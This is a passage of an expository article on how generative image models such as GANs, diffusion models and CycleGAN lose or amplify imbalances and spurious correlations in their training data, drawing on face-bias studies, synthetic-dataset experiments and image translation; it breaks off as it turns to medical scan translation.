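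Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed measuring this variety with the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a generator can make N equally likely pictures, a batch of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) reports that Arora and Zhang tested DCGAN, an early and simple design, on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photos. At least half of the batches of about 400 generated faces contained a near-duplicate, which implies roughly 400², or 160,000, distinct faces, fewer than the number of training photos. The test can't distinguish a generator that makes few faces from one that makes many but favors some, since a single face that made up 10% of the output would probably produce duplicates in a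 batch of 20.

### Less variety for better pictures

Mode dropping happens during training, but people can also reduce a GAN's variety afterwards. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) describes a method called the truncation trick, which produced the paper's best pictures. It draws latent codes from a narrower distribution than the one used in training, by redrawing any number in the code whose size exceeds a threshold. As the threshold was lowered, individual pictures improved but the range of pictures shrank. FID, which measures both quality and variety, at first got better and then sharply worse.

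StyleGAN's version, which put green feathers on every parrot, moves the processed latent code w toward the average code w̄. *TopP&R* (2023) writes it as

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 nothing changes, and with ψ = 0 every face is the same average face.

A simplified example shows why this hurts minorities most, and how a moderate gain in quality can remove a small group almost completely. Suppose a face has a certain feature only when one number in its code, which follows a bell curve, is more than 1.75 standard deviations above average. Then 4% of faces have the feature. At ψ = 0.75, the original number has to be 2.33 standard deviations above average to reach the same point, so only 1% of faces have it. At ψ = 0.5, the original number has to be 3.5 standard deviations above average, and the share drops to 0.02%.

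### Engineering professors

Faces are a useful test of whether generators keep the proportions of their training data, because annotators can sort them into groups, though only by appearance. For *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) collected 17,245 headshots of engineering professors at American universities, most of whom are white men. They trained DCGAN and Progressive GAN three times each on the photos, then had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk classify the generated faces, using the majority vote as the label for each face.

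The workers judged that 20% of the real faces had mostly feminine features, compared with 6.67% of DCGAN's. Progressive GAN showed no comparable drop in feminine faces. The workers classified 24% of the real faces as non-white, compared with 1.33% of DCGAN's and 11.33% of Progressive GAN's. They agreed less about DCGAN's female and non-white faces, which suggests that those faces were less clear.

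The workers judged 150 faces from each GAN but apparently only 50 real ones, so the true share of non-white professors could be anywhere from about 12% to 36%. DCGAN produced two non-white faces out of 150 (about 1%), which is far below that range. Progressive GAN produced 17 (about 11%), which is close to the lower end, so the evidence against it is much weaker.

Jain and colleagues also trained CycleGAN, which restyles existing photos, to make celebrities look like engineering professors. It added glasses and smiles, but also lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and made women's faces more masculine. They illustrate this with examples rather than counts.

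### Training sets with a known balance

Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, got a different result by controlling the training data. They assembled three sets of 12,000 faces, in which 80%, 50% or 20% were Black and the rest white, according to existing labels. On each set, they trained a version of StyleGAN2 designed for small collections. Annotators then labelled about 1,000 training photos and 1,000 generated faces per set. In all three cases, the training share of Black faces was within the 95% confidence interval around the generated share. With samples of this size, the interval extends about 2.5 percentage points either way for a share of 20%, so the study could have missed a small shift, but not one as large as DCGAN's collapse.

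Differences in GAN design and training time could explain why the two studies disagree. StyleGAN2 is a newer design, and the improvement from WGAN-GP to StyleGAN on bedrooms suggests that better GANs keep proportions more faithfully. Fifty passes over Jain and colleagues' photos come to fewer than 900,000 images, counting repeats, while Maluleke and colleagues trained on 25 million, so their GANs had nearly 30 times as long to learn the less common faces. Nobody has varied the design and the training time separately on the same faces, so we can't tell which mattered more.

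Maluleke and colleagues also examined Nvidia's FFHQ faces. In a sample of 1,000, annotators classified 69% as white, 4% as Black and 27% as neither. Without truncation, a generator trained on FFHQ produced roughly the same shares. Truncation at ψ = 0.5 reduced the share of Black faces, which was already low because of the training data, to 0%.

To check that truncation favours the larger group, researchers used an automatic classifier to label 10,000 faces at each of 11 truncation settings. The classifier was right only 84% of the time, but the trend was clear. In the generator trained mostly on Black faces, stronger truncation made Black faces more common. Annotators preferred a face made at ψ = 0.5 to an untruncated one 58.7% of the time, so choosing the setting that looks best tends to exaggerate the imbalance.

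The quality of the faces was harder to assess. Annotators ranked generated white faces above generated Black faces whatever the training mix. They also preferred real photos of white people to real photos of Black people 55.2% of the time, so the gap can't be due to the generator alone. The photos may have differed in quality, or the annotators may have been biased. FID was almost the same for the three generators, between 5.60 and 5.68.

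### What a high discriminator score means

The generator learns from the discriminator's scores, so a discriminator that scores some kinds of faces higher than others could skew the output even if the data were balanced. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias in Nvidia's trained StyleGAN3 model. They ranked every FFHQ photo by the score its discriminator gave. Raters classified nearly three-quarters of the people in the top 100 as white and none as Black. In the bottom 100, Black people were the largest group.

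Scores rose steadily with the photo's brightness, and red and pink raised them further. In a second test, with about 1,000 faces from Google Images, men with long hair scored lower than men with short hair, and Black men with long hair scored lowest of all. Hair length made little difference for Asian and white women.

Very bright photos and pink hair are both uncommon in FFHQ, so Grissom and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data can't explain the scores, and they call the preferences pathological. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an ideal discriminator scores a picture by how common that kind of picture is in the training photos relative to the generator's output. If the generator produced too little pink hair, pink hair should score highly even though it is rare in FFHQ. A low score for dark photos could likewise mean that the generator was producing too many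 of them.

The scores may still reflect a real fault in the discriminator, such as a crude reliance on brightness. But they come from one model at the end of its training, and the experiments did not measure how often its generator drew each group. Maluleke and colleagues did measure this for a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, and found that it preserved the training set's share of Black faces. StyleGAN3 inherited its discriminator from StyleGAN2, so a discriminator that scores Black faces low doesn't necessarily lead to a generator that omits them.

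### Amplification in diffusion models

The training error of a diffusion model includes every training picture, so the model is penalized more than a GAN for leaving a group out. Researchers disagree about whether diffusion models still exaggerate imbalances in their training pictures, partly because studies use different baselines. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), for instance, compared faces from eight text-to-image systems with the world's population. For all but the most skewed system, between 23% and 74% of the faces would have had to change racial group to match that population. The output is therefore unrepresentative, but the training photos may have been equally so. Testing whether the systems amplified the imbalance requires comparing their output with those photos.

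*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares generated pictures with held-out photos for models trained without prompts or labels on CelebA and on a set of fashion photos. The same classifier labeled 10,000 generated pictures and the held-out photos. For CelebA, the share of pictures with a given attribute differed between the two sets by an average of only 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes, such as eyeglasses or hats, and by 3.25 points for attributes that are a matter of degree, such as "young" or "wavy hair".

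Much of the difference between the two groups probably comes from the classifier. Many faces are near the border between "young" and "not young", so a slight change in the pictures moves many across it, while few faces are near the border between "glasses" and "no glasses". BigGAN, from the paper that named the truncation trick, had larger shifts than the best diffusion model, although its pictures scored almost as well. Zhang and colleagues averaged the size of the shifts regardless of direction, so their figures don't show whether common attributes became more common.

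A model can also produce an imbalance that its training data don't have. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures with equal numbers in each of ten classes. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) reports that a diffusion model trained on it without labels drew too many horses and cars and too few birds and deer. The size of the imbalance depended on the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise. The measure below is roughly the average fraction by which a class is too common or too rare, so 0.10 means about 10%.

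| Sampler | Imbalance | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adds fresh noise, 256 steps | 0.171 | 0.054 |
| Adds fresh noise, 512 steps | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Adds fresh noise, 1,024 steps | 0.137 | 0.076 |
| No fresh noise, 18 steps (standard) | 0.095 | 0.024 |

An imbalance of 10–15% remained with more careful samplers, so Khilar attributes that much to the trained network and the rest to the coarse sampler. To find out when a picture's class is decided, Khilar paused 320 unfinished pictures at 12 stages and restarted each one 12 times from every stage. The choice between vehicle and animal was settled first, at about twice the noise level of the choice of exact class. The imbalance became visible during that first choice. Nudging the sampler toward equal classes reduced the imbalance from 0.119 to 0.074 and left FID almost unchanged.

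Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) also found in *How I Met Your Bias* that the sampler matters, but in the opposite direction. When they asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of lawyers, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as they increased the number of steps, and it kept rising after picture quality had levelled off. Stronger guidance had a similar effect in their other models. They knew the proportions in those models' training data, and the same trained network could fall short of those proportions or exceed them depending on the settings.

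The two results may be compatible. Roos and colleagues suggest that numerical errors from large steps push pictures away from the most common outcomes. With heavily skewed data, such errors would make minority outcomes more frequent. CIFAR-10 has no majority class, so errors that affect classes unequally can only create an imbalance. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same samplers on balanced and skewed versions of the same dataset.

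The effect of network size is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues found smaller shifts in a large diffusion model than in a small one. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) reports that, on CelebA, deeper networks produced majority faces from the same starting noise that had produced minority faces in shallow ones. The first study varied the width of the layers, while the second varied the depth of the network. The second study also selected noise that had produced a minority face, and almost any other network would produce a majority face from much of that noise. Its result therefore has to be weighed against the cases where a majority face became a minority one.

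Training time could also matter, as it may have for the engineering professors. According to *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical study, a diffusion model can learn different groups at different stages of training. Stopping at the best point for one group may then leave another not learned well enough.

The training proportions are hard to establish for large text-to-image models. Roos and colleagues cite work by Preethi Seshadri and others, who compared Stable Diffusion's output with its training photos. The model at first seemed to exaggerate gender stereotypes, but much, though not all, of the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the training captions being more detailed than the short test prompts.

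*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled nearly 200 million people in a collection of web images closely related to Stable Diffusion's training data. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", it compared the share of women in captioned photos with the share in Stable Diffusion's pictures. A straight line fitted to the data accounted for about 64% of the variation between words. The composition of the data explains most of the model's gender associations, but this figure doesn't measure how much the model amplifies them. If the model doubled every departure from an even split, the points would still lie on a perfect line with a steeper slope.

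## Artificial datasets with a planted correlation

Researchers can seldom tell whether two features in photos from the web occur together by nature, by chance or because of how someone chose the photos. Artificial pictures remove this uncertainty because the experimenter decides which features occur together.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, borrowed this approach from cognitive psychology. They made sets of pictures in which the number, colour, size, shape or position of objects followed a chosen pattern, trained generators on them, and measured the same features in the output. Some pictures showed coloured dots, partly red circles ("pies") or three handwritten digits. Others came from CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids.

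They compared WGAN-GP with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns by compressing pictures into short codes and reconstructing the pictures from those codes. They built each model with and without convolutional layers, and all four versions behaved similarly. So neither the adversarial objective nor the convolutional layers can be the only cause of the results described below.

### Training on one value or two

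The simplest regularity to plant is a feature that never varies. When every training picture had exactly six dots, the GAN drew pictures with four to nine. The counts centred on six, leaning slightly upwards, and spread more widely when the training pictures had more dots. The training sets had between 100,000 and a million pictures, so a shortage of examples did not cause this variation.

In the pie images, Zhao and colleagues fixed the red portion at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The red portions of the generated pies formed a bell curve around the training value, and the curve was narrower at 10% and 90% than at the values in between. Size and position varied much less, though the generated circles tended to be slightly too large.

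The researchers then trained on two proportions of red at once. With pies that were 30% or 90% red, the distribution of red in the output had two separate peaks, each much like the one from training on that proportion alone. With 30% and 40%, the peaks merged, and the most common pie was 35% red, which no training picture had shown. People make a similar error when they find the average of several examples familiar, though they have never seen it.

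### Does the model draw yellow cubes?

To introduce combinations of features, Zhao and colleagues ask whether a model trained on pictures of red cubes, red spheres and yellow spheres will draw yellow cubes.

They tested larger versions of this problem with two-object CLEVR scenes. The small version had four pairs of shapes and four pairs of colours. Every combination was equally common, except that a torus (a ring) with a cone always appeared as a blue torus and a red cone. The large version had nine shape pairs and nine colour pairs, and a cone with a cylinder appeared in only two of the colour pairs. The counts below are for the shape pairs with restricted colours.

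| Version | Colour pairs in training | Generated pictures | With new colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1 of 4 | 24 | 5 |
| 9 × 9 | 2 of 9 | 37 | 26 |

The planted link mostly held in the small version but almost disappeared in the large one, since completely random colours would have given about 29 new combinations out of 37. The restricted shapes stayed about as rare as in training, so the new colours appeared in place of permitted ones.

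The experiment with pies gave the same result on a larger scale. The pies varied in size, horizontal and vertical position, and proportion of red, which allowed 2,025 combinations. Models trained on 10 or 20 of these produced almost no others, but models trained on about 100 produced many new ones. Using a network eight times as large made no difference, and neither did halving or doubling the number of training pictures. The models also produced almost all of the training combinations, unlike DCGAN, which Zhao and colleagues had avoided because it drops so many.

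These experiments all used far more than three combinations, so a GAN or VAE trained on only three would probably draw few or no yellow cubes. Whether it should draw them depends on the maker's purpose. Zhao and colleagues mention the absence of black swans as a case where a model should keep to the combinations it has seen. But Australia has black swans, so even this link could be a dataset bias.

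### Why the pictures cannot settle the question

Two colours and two shapes make four kinds of object, and there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of kinds. Three kinds appear in the training pictures, and only two sets include all three, one with yellow cubes and one without. For the pies, 100 of the 2,025 combinations appear in the training pictures, which leaves 2¹⁹²⁵ sets.

Statistics can help only if we know how the pictures were collected. Suppose there are 100 of each of the three kinds. If colour and shape were independent, with two thirds of the objects red and one third cubes, a ninth of the pictures should show yellow cubes. The chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 is (8/9)³⁰⁰, less than one in a quadrillion, so their absence would be strong evidence against independence. But if the collector left out yellow cubes on purpose, their absence is no evidence either way about whether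 colour and shape are linked, and we can't tell from the pictures alone which of the two happened.

A model that treated every absence from its training set as a rule could only copy its training pictures. A red cube two pixels to the left of any in the training set is just as absent as a yellow cube. The model has to treat some absences as accidental, and the network's design and training determine which ones. Researchers call this tendency to generalize in some ways and not others the model's inductive bias.

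*Spurious samples in deep generative models* (Kégl, Cherti and Kazakçı, 2018) shows how hard it is to train an autoencoder to reconstruct one set of pictures but not others. The researchers trained 187 autoencoders to reconstruct handwritten digits, then tested them on mathematical symbols. The most selective network that could reconstruct 99.5% of the digits also reconstructed about 30% of the symbols. No network could reject 95% of the symbols without also rejecting about 40% of the digits.

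The problem is even clearer in a model that receives colour and shape as labels. Its training error is a sum over the training pictures, none of which is labelled "yellow cube". Two networks can therefore behave identically on the other three labels and completely differently on this one, yet have the same training error.

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained ten diffusion models on arrows at every angle from 45° to 315°, changing only the random seed, then asked each model for the missing angles. All ten drew the training angles accurately. On the missing angles, four had average errors below 2°, three were off by 8° to 15°, and three failed near 0°, with errors above 30°.

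The form of the labels can also matter. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained diffusion models on CLEVR scenes with one to three objects, then tested them on scenes with more. The model could place up to seven objects when the labels gave the number of objects in each cell of a grid, but no more than three when they gave the same positions as a list of coordinates. The pictures and the main network were identical in both cases.

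### Held-out combinations in diffusion models

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) was an early controlled test of whether diffusion models can combine features in new ways. Sethi and colleagues have since measured how success depends on the share of combinations in the training set. They drew simple shapes in images of 64 × 64 pixels, trained on a quarter, a half or three quarters of the possible combinations, and tested on the rest. Every colour, shape and size still appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of held-out pictures in which the feature in the second column was correct.

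| Features combined | Feature measured | 25% seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
| Colour and number | Number | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| Shape and number | Shape | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The bottom row is the exception. Most of those pictures showed objects that touched and merged, which made both features hard to measure.

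Sethi and colleagues varied how many colours each shape had in training while keeping the total number of pictures at about 15,000. With two colours per shape on average, the model got about 40% of the combinations of shape and colour left out of training right. With four, it got between 59% and 100% right, and with six or more it made no mistakes. Adding pictures of combinations already in the training set did not consistently improve the results. Showing the model cubes in several other colours is therefore a better way to break a planted link between cubes and red than adding more red cubes.

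Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, found a similar dependence in scenes with several objects. They arranged ten colours and ten values of a second feature in a grid and held up to eight diagonals, or 80 of the 100 combinations, out of training. The models got worse as the researchers held out more combinations, even though the number of training pictures stayed about the same. New pairs of colours for a sphere and a cube were the easiest, then new pairs of colour and number, then new pairs of colour and relative position.

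Asking for an unfamiliar value of one feature can also make a model get another feature wrong. Sethi and colleagues trained a model on size, position, shape and colour together. When they asked for a position outside the training range, shape accuracy fell from 100% to 32%, while the colour was always right. Requests to text-to-image systems can also conflict with the combinations that were usual in training.

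### Rules that hold in every training picture

The opposite test is to plant a rule without exceptions and count how many generated pictures obey it. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) used drawings of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. A coarse rule put the sun and the shadow on opposite sides of the pole, and an exact one put the sun, the top of the pole and the end of the shadow on a straight line. Three other tasks used rectangles, circles and squares with fixed proportions.

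The test used 2,000 generated pictures per task. Between 25% and 42% lacked a required element, but among the rest, only one picture across all four tasks broke a coarse rule. The pictures followed the exact rules much less often. In the sun task, only ten came within 1% of the correct ratio.

That tolerance is very strict for pictures 32 pixels wide, where one pixel is 10% of a ten-pixel shadow. A fairer measure is R², which is 1 when the measurements fit a straight line perfectly. R² was close to 1 for the training pictures and between 0.57 and 0.85 for the generated ones, so the models had learned the proportions approximately.

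Han and colleagues also prove that a simple diffusion model has a persistent error on a rule that links two patches, and they attribute the error to the training objective. But the network in their proof processes each patch separately, so it cannot use one patch when it generates the other and would fail under any objective.

A rule's complexity has a large effect. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026) used black-and-white pictures of 36 pixels, whose pixels were divided into groups of equal size. Each group had to contain an even number of black pixels. In a group of two, both pixels must therefore have the same colour, which is about the simplest correlation one can plant.

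| Pixels per group | Training steps until over 90% of pictures obeyed the rule |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 |
| 3 | About 10,000 |
| 4 | About 100,000 |
| 6 | Unreliable |
| 9 or more | Not within 1,000,000 |

Meanwhile, the models gradually began to copy whole training pictures. Whatever the rule, copies made up 10% of the output after about 35 × N^1.14 steps, where N is the number of training pictures, or roughly 460,000 steps for 4,096 pictures. After a model learns the rule and before it starts copying, it produces new pictures that obey the rule. With groups of six, the model learned the rule from 4,096 or more training pictures, but with only 1,024 or 2,048 it began copying first and never learned the rule.

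The bracket rows of Lu and colleagues, which had 8 or 16 symbols under one such rule, were near or beyond this limit. By contrast, a spurious link between two features may be as easy to learn as a group of two. Stopping training early can prevent copying, but it probably won't stop the model from learning a simple link.

Nearly all the valid groups in the new pictures had already appeared in training, and only their arrangement was new. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) describes a similar limit for hierarchical rules. Models trained on a moderate amount of data produced output that was consistent locally but not as a whole.

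### How local patches recombine

The patch theory of Kamb and Ganguli explains how a diffusion model can break a rule that every training picture obeys. Let x be a noisy picture, a the strength of the original picture that remains in it, and 1 − a² the variance of the noise. The best estimate of the clean picture is a weighted average of the training pictures xᵢ:

x̂ = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − axᵢ‖² / (2(1 − a²)))

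A training picture gets more weight the closer it is to the noisy picture. As the noise disappears, one training picture's weight approaches 1 and the result is a copy of that picture. In the local version, each pixel has its own set of weights, calculated only from the pixels around it.

A training set might contain two pictures of two pixels each, one all white (1, 1) and one all black (−1, −1), with the planted rule that the pixels match. If a² = 0.5 and the noisy picture is (0.9, −0.4), the weights calculated from both pixels are 0.80 for the white picture and 0.20 for the black one, so the estimate is 0.61 for each pixel. If each pixel uses only its own value, the estimates are 0.85 and −0.51, and the process moves towards one white and one black pixel. Over many random starts, half of the pictures from this local version break the rule.

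The other constraint in Kamb and Ganguli's theory is that the same calculation applies everywhere. On its own, this would allow only shifted copies of whole training pictures. The constraint to local neighbourhoods would, on its own, allow patches from different pictures to be combined, but only with each patch in its original place. With both constraints, a patch can come from anywhere in any training picture. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) notes that the formulas require a sum over every patch in the training data.

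This mechanism could place a red cube next to a yellow sphere in a new arrangement, but it has no obvious way to make a yellow cube, because no training patch shows a yellow corner. The CLEVR test of Zhao and colleagues was easier in this respect, since every coloured object in the new combinations had appeared in other scenes. Sethi and colleagues' models produced single shapes in new colours, so they must have done more than rearrange patches.

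Bradley extends the theory to models with labels. If each label controls a separate part of the picture, the correct calculation for a pixel uses only the part containing that pixel and the label for that part. Bradley proves that the reverse also holds. The model that could place seven objects relied mainly on nearby labels, while the one that received a list did not.

To test whether this was the cause, Bradley took a third model, whose labels gave the position of only one object in each scene. This model could place no more than two objects. Bradley then rebuilt the network so that each pixel could use only nearby pixels and labels. After training on the same pictures and labels, the rebuilt network placed up to nine. The design of the network can therefore determine which rule a model learns from the same data.

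Colour and shape affect the same pixels, so this version of the theory doesn't cover them. Bradley suggests they may be separate in the network's internal features instead, and found some evidence of this in the text-to-image model SDXL.

The data may also help to determine how locally a network works, as Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025). Lu and colleagues explain their own results in a related way. They argue that because any two symbols in their pictures were independent, a network gained little by looking beyond each one.

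This is true of the brackets but not of the digits. Among the 670 valid squares, ten have a 9 at both the top left and the bottom left, but only one has a 9 at the top left and a 0 at the bottom left. The U-Net still drew each digit mostly from its own pixels, so the lack of links between pairs can't fully explain why it worked so locally.

### Correcting a spurious link

If a maker knows which link is spurious, one remedy is to give rare combinations more influence during training. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, do this by fine-tuning a finished model. They assume that an attribute, such as colour, influences both the label, such as "cube", and the output, and that the label also influences the output. The link between attribute and label is the spurious part. Their target is a world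 in which the two are independent, so each example gets the weight

w = P(label) / P(label | attribute)

Suppose half of all objects are cubes, but only 10% of the yellow ones are. A yellow cube then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If 90% of the red objects are cubes, a red cube gets 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. If there were no yellow cubes, the weight would be infinite, so the method requires some examples of every combination.

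A diffusion model learns to predict the noise ε in a noisy example. Sakurai and Yamanishi replace this target with

ε̃ = ε_base + ηw(ε − ε_base)

where ε_base is the finished model's prediction and η is a step size, which they set to 1. The form comes from doubly robust estimation in statistics, where an estimate stays correct if either of its two ingredients is right. Here, a perfect base model needs no correction, so wrong weights do no harm. If the base model is wrong, correct weights still point the correction in the right direction.

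On average, a network that learned the new target perfectly would multiply the base model's error by 1 − ηw. The error shrinks only if ηw is between 0 and 2, so Sakurai and Yamanishi cap the weights at 1.9. The cap lowers the yellow cube's weight from 5 to 1.9, which weakens the correction where it is most needed.

The formula also shows that a weight of 1, which is ordinary training, would remove the error in this ideal case, so the benefit of other weights must come from the limits of real training. Early in fine-tuning, examples with large weights have more influence on the parameters that all combinations share.

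Sakurai and Yamanishi tested the method on two artificial sets of points, using combinations that were extremely rare in training. The table gives the median distance between the generated points and the true ones.

| Method | Clusters | Spiral "Swiss roll" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.734 | 4.785 |
| Base model with guidance | 1.555 | 4.080 |
| Weighted training from scratch | 0.698 | 3.770 |
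| Doubly robust correction | 0.719 | 3.661 |

The correction did about as well as weighted training from scratch, with 40 extra passes over the data instead of 100 to 200. The correction made little difference on the clusters, where the base model was already good. Guidance made results on the clusters worse by pulling the output towards common combinations.

Further training alone might have produced part of the gain on the spiral. As a control, Sakurai and Yamanishi trained with random weights between 0 and 1.9, which average almost 1 and so come close to ordinary training. The distance fell by about 8%, compared with 23% for the real weights, so most of the gain probably came from the weighting.

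They also used the method to generate extra training data for two classifiers, with one run for each dataset. One classifier predicted who would pass the bar exam. Among people who failed, it wrongly predicted a pass far more often for white people than for others, and the extra data narrowed that gap from 51 to 44 percentage points. Duplicating misclassified examples narrowed it more, to 31 points, but lowered accuracy slightly more.

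The other classifier detected toxic comments. It flagged harmless comments more often when they mentioned Black people, and the extra data reduced this gap from 8.2 to 4.6 points. Sakurai and Yamanishi have not yet tried the method on images.

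## Horses, zebras and brain scans in image translation

An image translator turns an existing picture into another kind, such as a photo of a horse into one of a zebra, or one type of brain scan into another. Most of the input should stay the same. Regularities in the training pictures can therefore do a new kind of harm, in which the translator changes something true about the input to match the collection it is imitating.

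An image translator is easiest to train on matching pairs, such as an aerial photo and a map of the same place, but no one can photograph the same animal in the same pose as both a horse and a zebra. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced CycleGAN, a method that needs only two separate collections of images. For this task they used 939 photos of wild horses and 1,177 of zebras, all from ImageNet.

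### Two generators and a round trip

CycleGAN trains two generators together. G turns pictures from collection X (horses) into pictures like those in collection Y (zebras), and F does the reverse. Each has its own discriminator. D_Y learns to tell real zebra photos from G's output, and D_X does the same for horses. The adversarial loss is the usual GAN objective with a photo in place of the latent code:

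L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E[log D_Y(y)] + E[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))]

This loss does not tie the output to the input. G could turn each horse photo into an unrelated zebra photo, and the loss would still be at its minimum if the outputs as a whole matched the zebra collection. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which penalizes any difference between a picture and its translation there and back:

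L_cyc(G, F) = E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

The symbol ‖ ‖₁ stands for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The full objective is

L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λL_cyc(G, F)

with λ = 10. In practice they replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable and leaves the ideal discriminator's output the same.

Zhu and colleagues tested each part of the objective separately on street photos, where the translator had to label every pixel as road, car, tree and so on. With the cycle loss alone, it labeled 10% of the pixels correctly, compared with 58% for the full method. With the adversarial loss alone, it produced the same label map for every photo and still got 53% right, presumably because most street scenes have a similar layout.

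### Why the ground changes colour

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ian Goodfellow* (2019), Fridman recalled hearing Goodfellow, who invented GANs, point out that horses are usually on grass and zebras on drier terrain. Translating zebras into horses therefore tends to make the picture greener too.

The formula for the ideal discriminator shows why. Suppose that the ground is green in 80% of the horse photos and 30% of the zebra photos, and that G already turns horses into perfect zebras without touching the background. (These numbers are invented.) Then

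- on pictures with green ground, D* = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.80) ≈ 0.27;
- on pictures with dry ground, D* = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20) ≈ 0.78.

The zebras are flawless in both groups, but the generator G can raise its score by making green grass look dry, and it will keep doing so until only 30% of its pictures have green ground. CycleGAN's discriminators make this easy because they score overlapping patches of 70 × 70 pixels, some of which contain only grass.

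The cycle loss does little to prevent this. If G turns green ground brown and F turns it green again, the round trip restores the original and the loss is zero. Zhu and colleagues saw the same problem when they translated Monet's paintings into photographs and daytime scenes often came out as sunsets. They added a penalty for changing a picture that already belongs to the target collection, which helped to preserve the colours.

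In *Unsupervised Attention-guided Image-to-Image Translation*, Mejjati, Richardt and colleagues (2018) gave the translator a second network that marks the area to change. The marked area slowly spread from the animal to the whole picture. They attributed this to the discriminator, which could classify even a perfect zebra as fake because of the meadow background.

Not every change of background follows this pattern. In *Attention-GAN for Object Transfiguration in Wild Images*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2018) show an example in which CycleGAN turned a zebra into a horse and the green grass and trees brown, the opposite of what the animals' habitats would lead us to expect. They suggest that a generator can change the background in any way that still lets the other generator recover the original. The habitats explain why generators are pushed to change the background. But none of these studies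 counted how often grass became dry or dry ground became grass, so we can't tell how much of the change the habitats cause.

Another gap in the training data is that it has no pictures of people riding horses or zebras. Zhu and colleagues gave this as the reason CycleGAN failed on a photo of a horse with a rider. Chen and colleagues reported a similar case, in which CycleGAN painted black and white stripes on a man's face. A generator trained only on wild horses can do well by putting stripes on whatever stands out from the landscape. That would be a shortcut in the strict sense, since it works on the training photos but fails when a person is in the picture.

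### Confining the change to the animal

Both groups tried to protect the background with a mask. An extra network produces a map a, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the final picture combines the translation with the original:

s′ = a · G(s) + (1 − a) · s

The original pixel stays where a is 0, and the translated pixel replaces it where a is 1. If a is 1 everywhere, the method is ordinary CycleGAN.

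Mejjati and colleagues froze the mask network after 30 passes through the data to stop the mask from spreading. From then on, they showed the discriminators only the marked areas. They scored the results with the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a relative of FID, averaging the distances to the horse photos and to the zebra photos. A translator scores well on this average if it changes the animal and keeps its surroundings.

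| Method, horses to zebras | KID × 100 (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 10.25 |
| Mask that keeps training | 8.28 |
| Mask frozen after 30 passes | 7.77 |
| Frozen mask, discriminators limited to marked areas | 6.93 |

The mask accounted for most of the gain, but hiding the background from the discriminators also helped. In the other direction, from zebras to horses, the masked version left pictures without zebras unchanged, whereas the other methods added horse-like textures to the scenery.

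Chen and colleagues compared backgrounds before and after translation, using photos in which people had outlined the animals. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.67 with CycleGAN and 0.90 with a learned mask. A stronger penalty on the size of the mask raised the similarity to 0.94, but the mask then no longer covered the whole horse.

With the learned mask, the rider's face still came out striped. A version trained on human-drawn outlines kept the stripes off the face and raised the similarity to 0.95. That version was also trained on a different set of photos, which may have included riders, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

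### Tumours that appear and vanish

The same objective that is harmless in pictures of zebras is dangerous in medicine. MRI scanners can image a brain in several ways, each with a different contrast between tissues, and researchers have used translators to estimate one kind of scan from another. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* that such a translator can add a tumour to a scan or remove one.

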